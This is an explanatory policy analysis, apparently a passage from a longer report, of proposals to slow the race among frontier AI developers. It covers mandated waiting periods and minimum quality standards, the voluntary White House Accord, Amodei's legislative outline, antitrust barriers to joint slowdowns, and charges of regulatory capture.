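### Waiting periods and minimum standards

Qi argues that such a queue can make AI products worse. In the earlier example, where the first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market, the first release comes after about 0.72 years at a quality of 0.51. Suppose the law makes firms wait half a year between announcing a finished model and releasing it, and forbids changes in the meantime, as with a drug under review. Qi reasons that firms will announce half a year sooner to keep the same release date, which would mean freezing their models after only 0.22 years, at a quality of about 0.20.

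Qi's own equations don't support this. The half-year wait delays both the first firm's and the second firm's income and lowers each by about 5 percent, so it doesn't change whether going first or second is better. The first firm would still announce after 0.72 years and would release after 1.22, with quality still at 0.51.

Qi's result requires something else to fix the release date, such as a foreign rival that is exempt from the wait and will release after 0.72 years. Even that isn't enough in this example, because a firm that beat the foreign rival with a model of quality 0.20 would earn 0.11, while one that took longer and came second would earn 0.27. The firm would hurry only if the first release won nearly 80 percent of the market.

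Qi accepts that the result also fails if developers can keep improving their models during the wait. In that case, Qi expects the release to come after 1.22 years, at a quality of 0.70. But this assumes that a firm can't announce until it has a finished model. If it could, it would announce after 0.22 years, keep working, and release the same product on the same day as before. A regulator that imposes a wait therefore has to define what starts the waiting period. It might also freeze a model's capabilities while allowing changes to its safeguards, since the point of waiting is to make the model safer.

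A minimum standard is harder to get around, because a firm gains nothing by filing early if its model isn't good enough. With Qi's usual weight on harm, the best quality for society is about 0.93, which takes 2.64 years to reach. If the law required that quality, both firms would release on that date and each would earn about 0.36, compared with 0.29 in the race. The standard reduces both the harm and the rush, whereas a tax on harm does much less about the rush. In Qi's main example, where the first firm gets 70 percent of the market, the tax delays release only from 0.38 years to 0.78.

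All this assumes that someone can measure quality, and that quality means safety. The European AI Act comes closest to setting such a standard. It requires adversarial testing and incident reports for the largest general-purpose models. Qi notes that the European bodies writing the technical standards have repeatedly been delayed, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a waiting period. A developer can also release first in a country without the standard. California's governor vetoed a bill with safety requirements for frontier developers in September 2024, and the law that replaced it a year later only requires disclosure.

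### The White House Accord

A limit on the speed of every developer would address both reasons for hurrying. If all of them slow down together, each gets the full benefit of a safer industry and none falls behind the others. American policy has so far set no such limit. Alberto reports that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

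On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers:

- Internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

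The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because arriving a month earlier still improves a lab's odds of winning the prize by as much as before. Audits can only reduce the danger at a given speed. Gan takes a rough limit on what they could achieve from the earlier scenario in which every lab had to do much more safety research. The labs raced faster in response, and the chance of disaster was still about 54 percent. Writing the four layers into law would make them compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

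Audits may be slightly more useful than this suggests. A company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it needs a way to confirm that they have, and an auditor could provide one. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may never see them.

### Amodei's proposals

Some people inside the industry want more than audits. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

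Amodei went further on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his main proposals:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
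- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before it could help to build a more advanced one.

The wait covers a developer's use of a new model in its own research, which rules about releases do not. That use can begin long before the developer sells the model. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic already keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

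A fixed wait before each new model can be used to build its successor would slow development most when AI is improving fastest. Suppose one model takes four months to build, the next takes two and the one after that takes one, because each model speeds up work on its successor. With a three-month wait for each model, the first step would take seven months instead of four, and the last would take four months instead of one. The whole sequence would take 16 months instead of 7, though the real delay would be shorter because developers could keep using older models. A fixed wait is better timed than a constant limit on research, which adds most of its delay early on.

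The wait doesn't remove the reward for speed, however. A developer that finishes training a month before its rival also finishes waiting a month earlier. In that respect the wait differs from Gan's common rule, which sets how much research every lab does. Developers could hurry through everything outside the waiting period, and would have a reason to describe capability research as safety research. If the rule covered only large advances, they might also split one into several small ones. The safety thresholds and the power to block a model are meant to catch developers that do this, but they depend on the kind of measurement that Europe has found difficult.

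Other critics want to stop this kind of development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. Zvi writes that Amodei presents his proposals as a minimum that laws could go beyond.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

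According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obstacle is antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But when competitors agree to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without weighing its benefits. An agreement between rivals to delay their next models is very close to an agreement to restrict output.

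Courts have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to release late, because an agreement to protect the public can have the same terms as one to exploit customers, and both can raise profits. In Qi's example, two firms that agreed to release late would each earn 0.36 instead of 0.29.

Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

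| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable; a court might not weigh the benefits at all |
| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Uncertain; there is an argument for weighing the benefits |
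| The law requires a pause | None |

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

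Felstead's analysis, written ten months earlier, suggests that the subscribers' main problem will be proving there was an agreement. Courts have refused to find it illegal for a few large rivals merely to watch each other and act alike. Several executives publicly praised the same essay, but that seems like weak evidence of an agreement, especially since their companies kept launching models. The Accord may be legally riskier because its signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

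A lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Private parties bring most American antitrust cases, so much of the risk would remain even if the government promised not to prosecute. Felstead notes that in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Guidance would probably help with shared tests and technical standards. According to Gan, the Justice Department already says it weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting. A joint slowdown is harder to defend. The safest way to get one is to pass a law that requires it, because a company that obeys a law has made no agreement with its rivals.

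### Do the rules protect the leading companies?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry turning regulation to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that the leading developers can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei proposes controls on AI but not on the officials who could switch it off.

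The worry about shutting out competitors is economically sound. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 50% for one that takes in $100 million. A law can exempt small companies, but a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier will eventually have to pay.

Adding a competitor can bring the first release forward. Suppose a third firm joins Qi's example, the first to release still gets 60 percent of the market, and the other two share the rest. The first release then comes after 0.28 years instead of 0.72. Fewer competitors might therefore be better on safety grounds alone, but this is a poor defence of rules that keep newcomers out. Customers would have less choice and probably pay more, and the remaining companies would still race each other.

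The best reply to Sacks is to ask whom each rule would burden. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to a model that advances the frontier. If Congress wrote the longer wait the same way and measured the frontier across the whole industry, the leader would have to wait up to 90 days while a follower could keep working until it caught up. Leads last only a few months, so the wait could erase most of the leader's advantage. A company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for that. According to Zvi, Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state laws, which an industry hoping to escape stricter rules would normally want.

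The compulsory assessments and audits are easier to criticise, because their cost burdens smaller developers most. The charge of regulatory capture also has some force against the Accord, which was signed by the president whom Sacks advises. The Accord's six companies will meet to write safety standards, and if Congress later makes those standards law, the companies' future competitors will have to comply with them.
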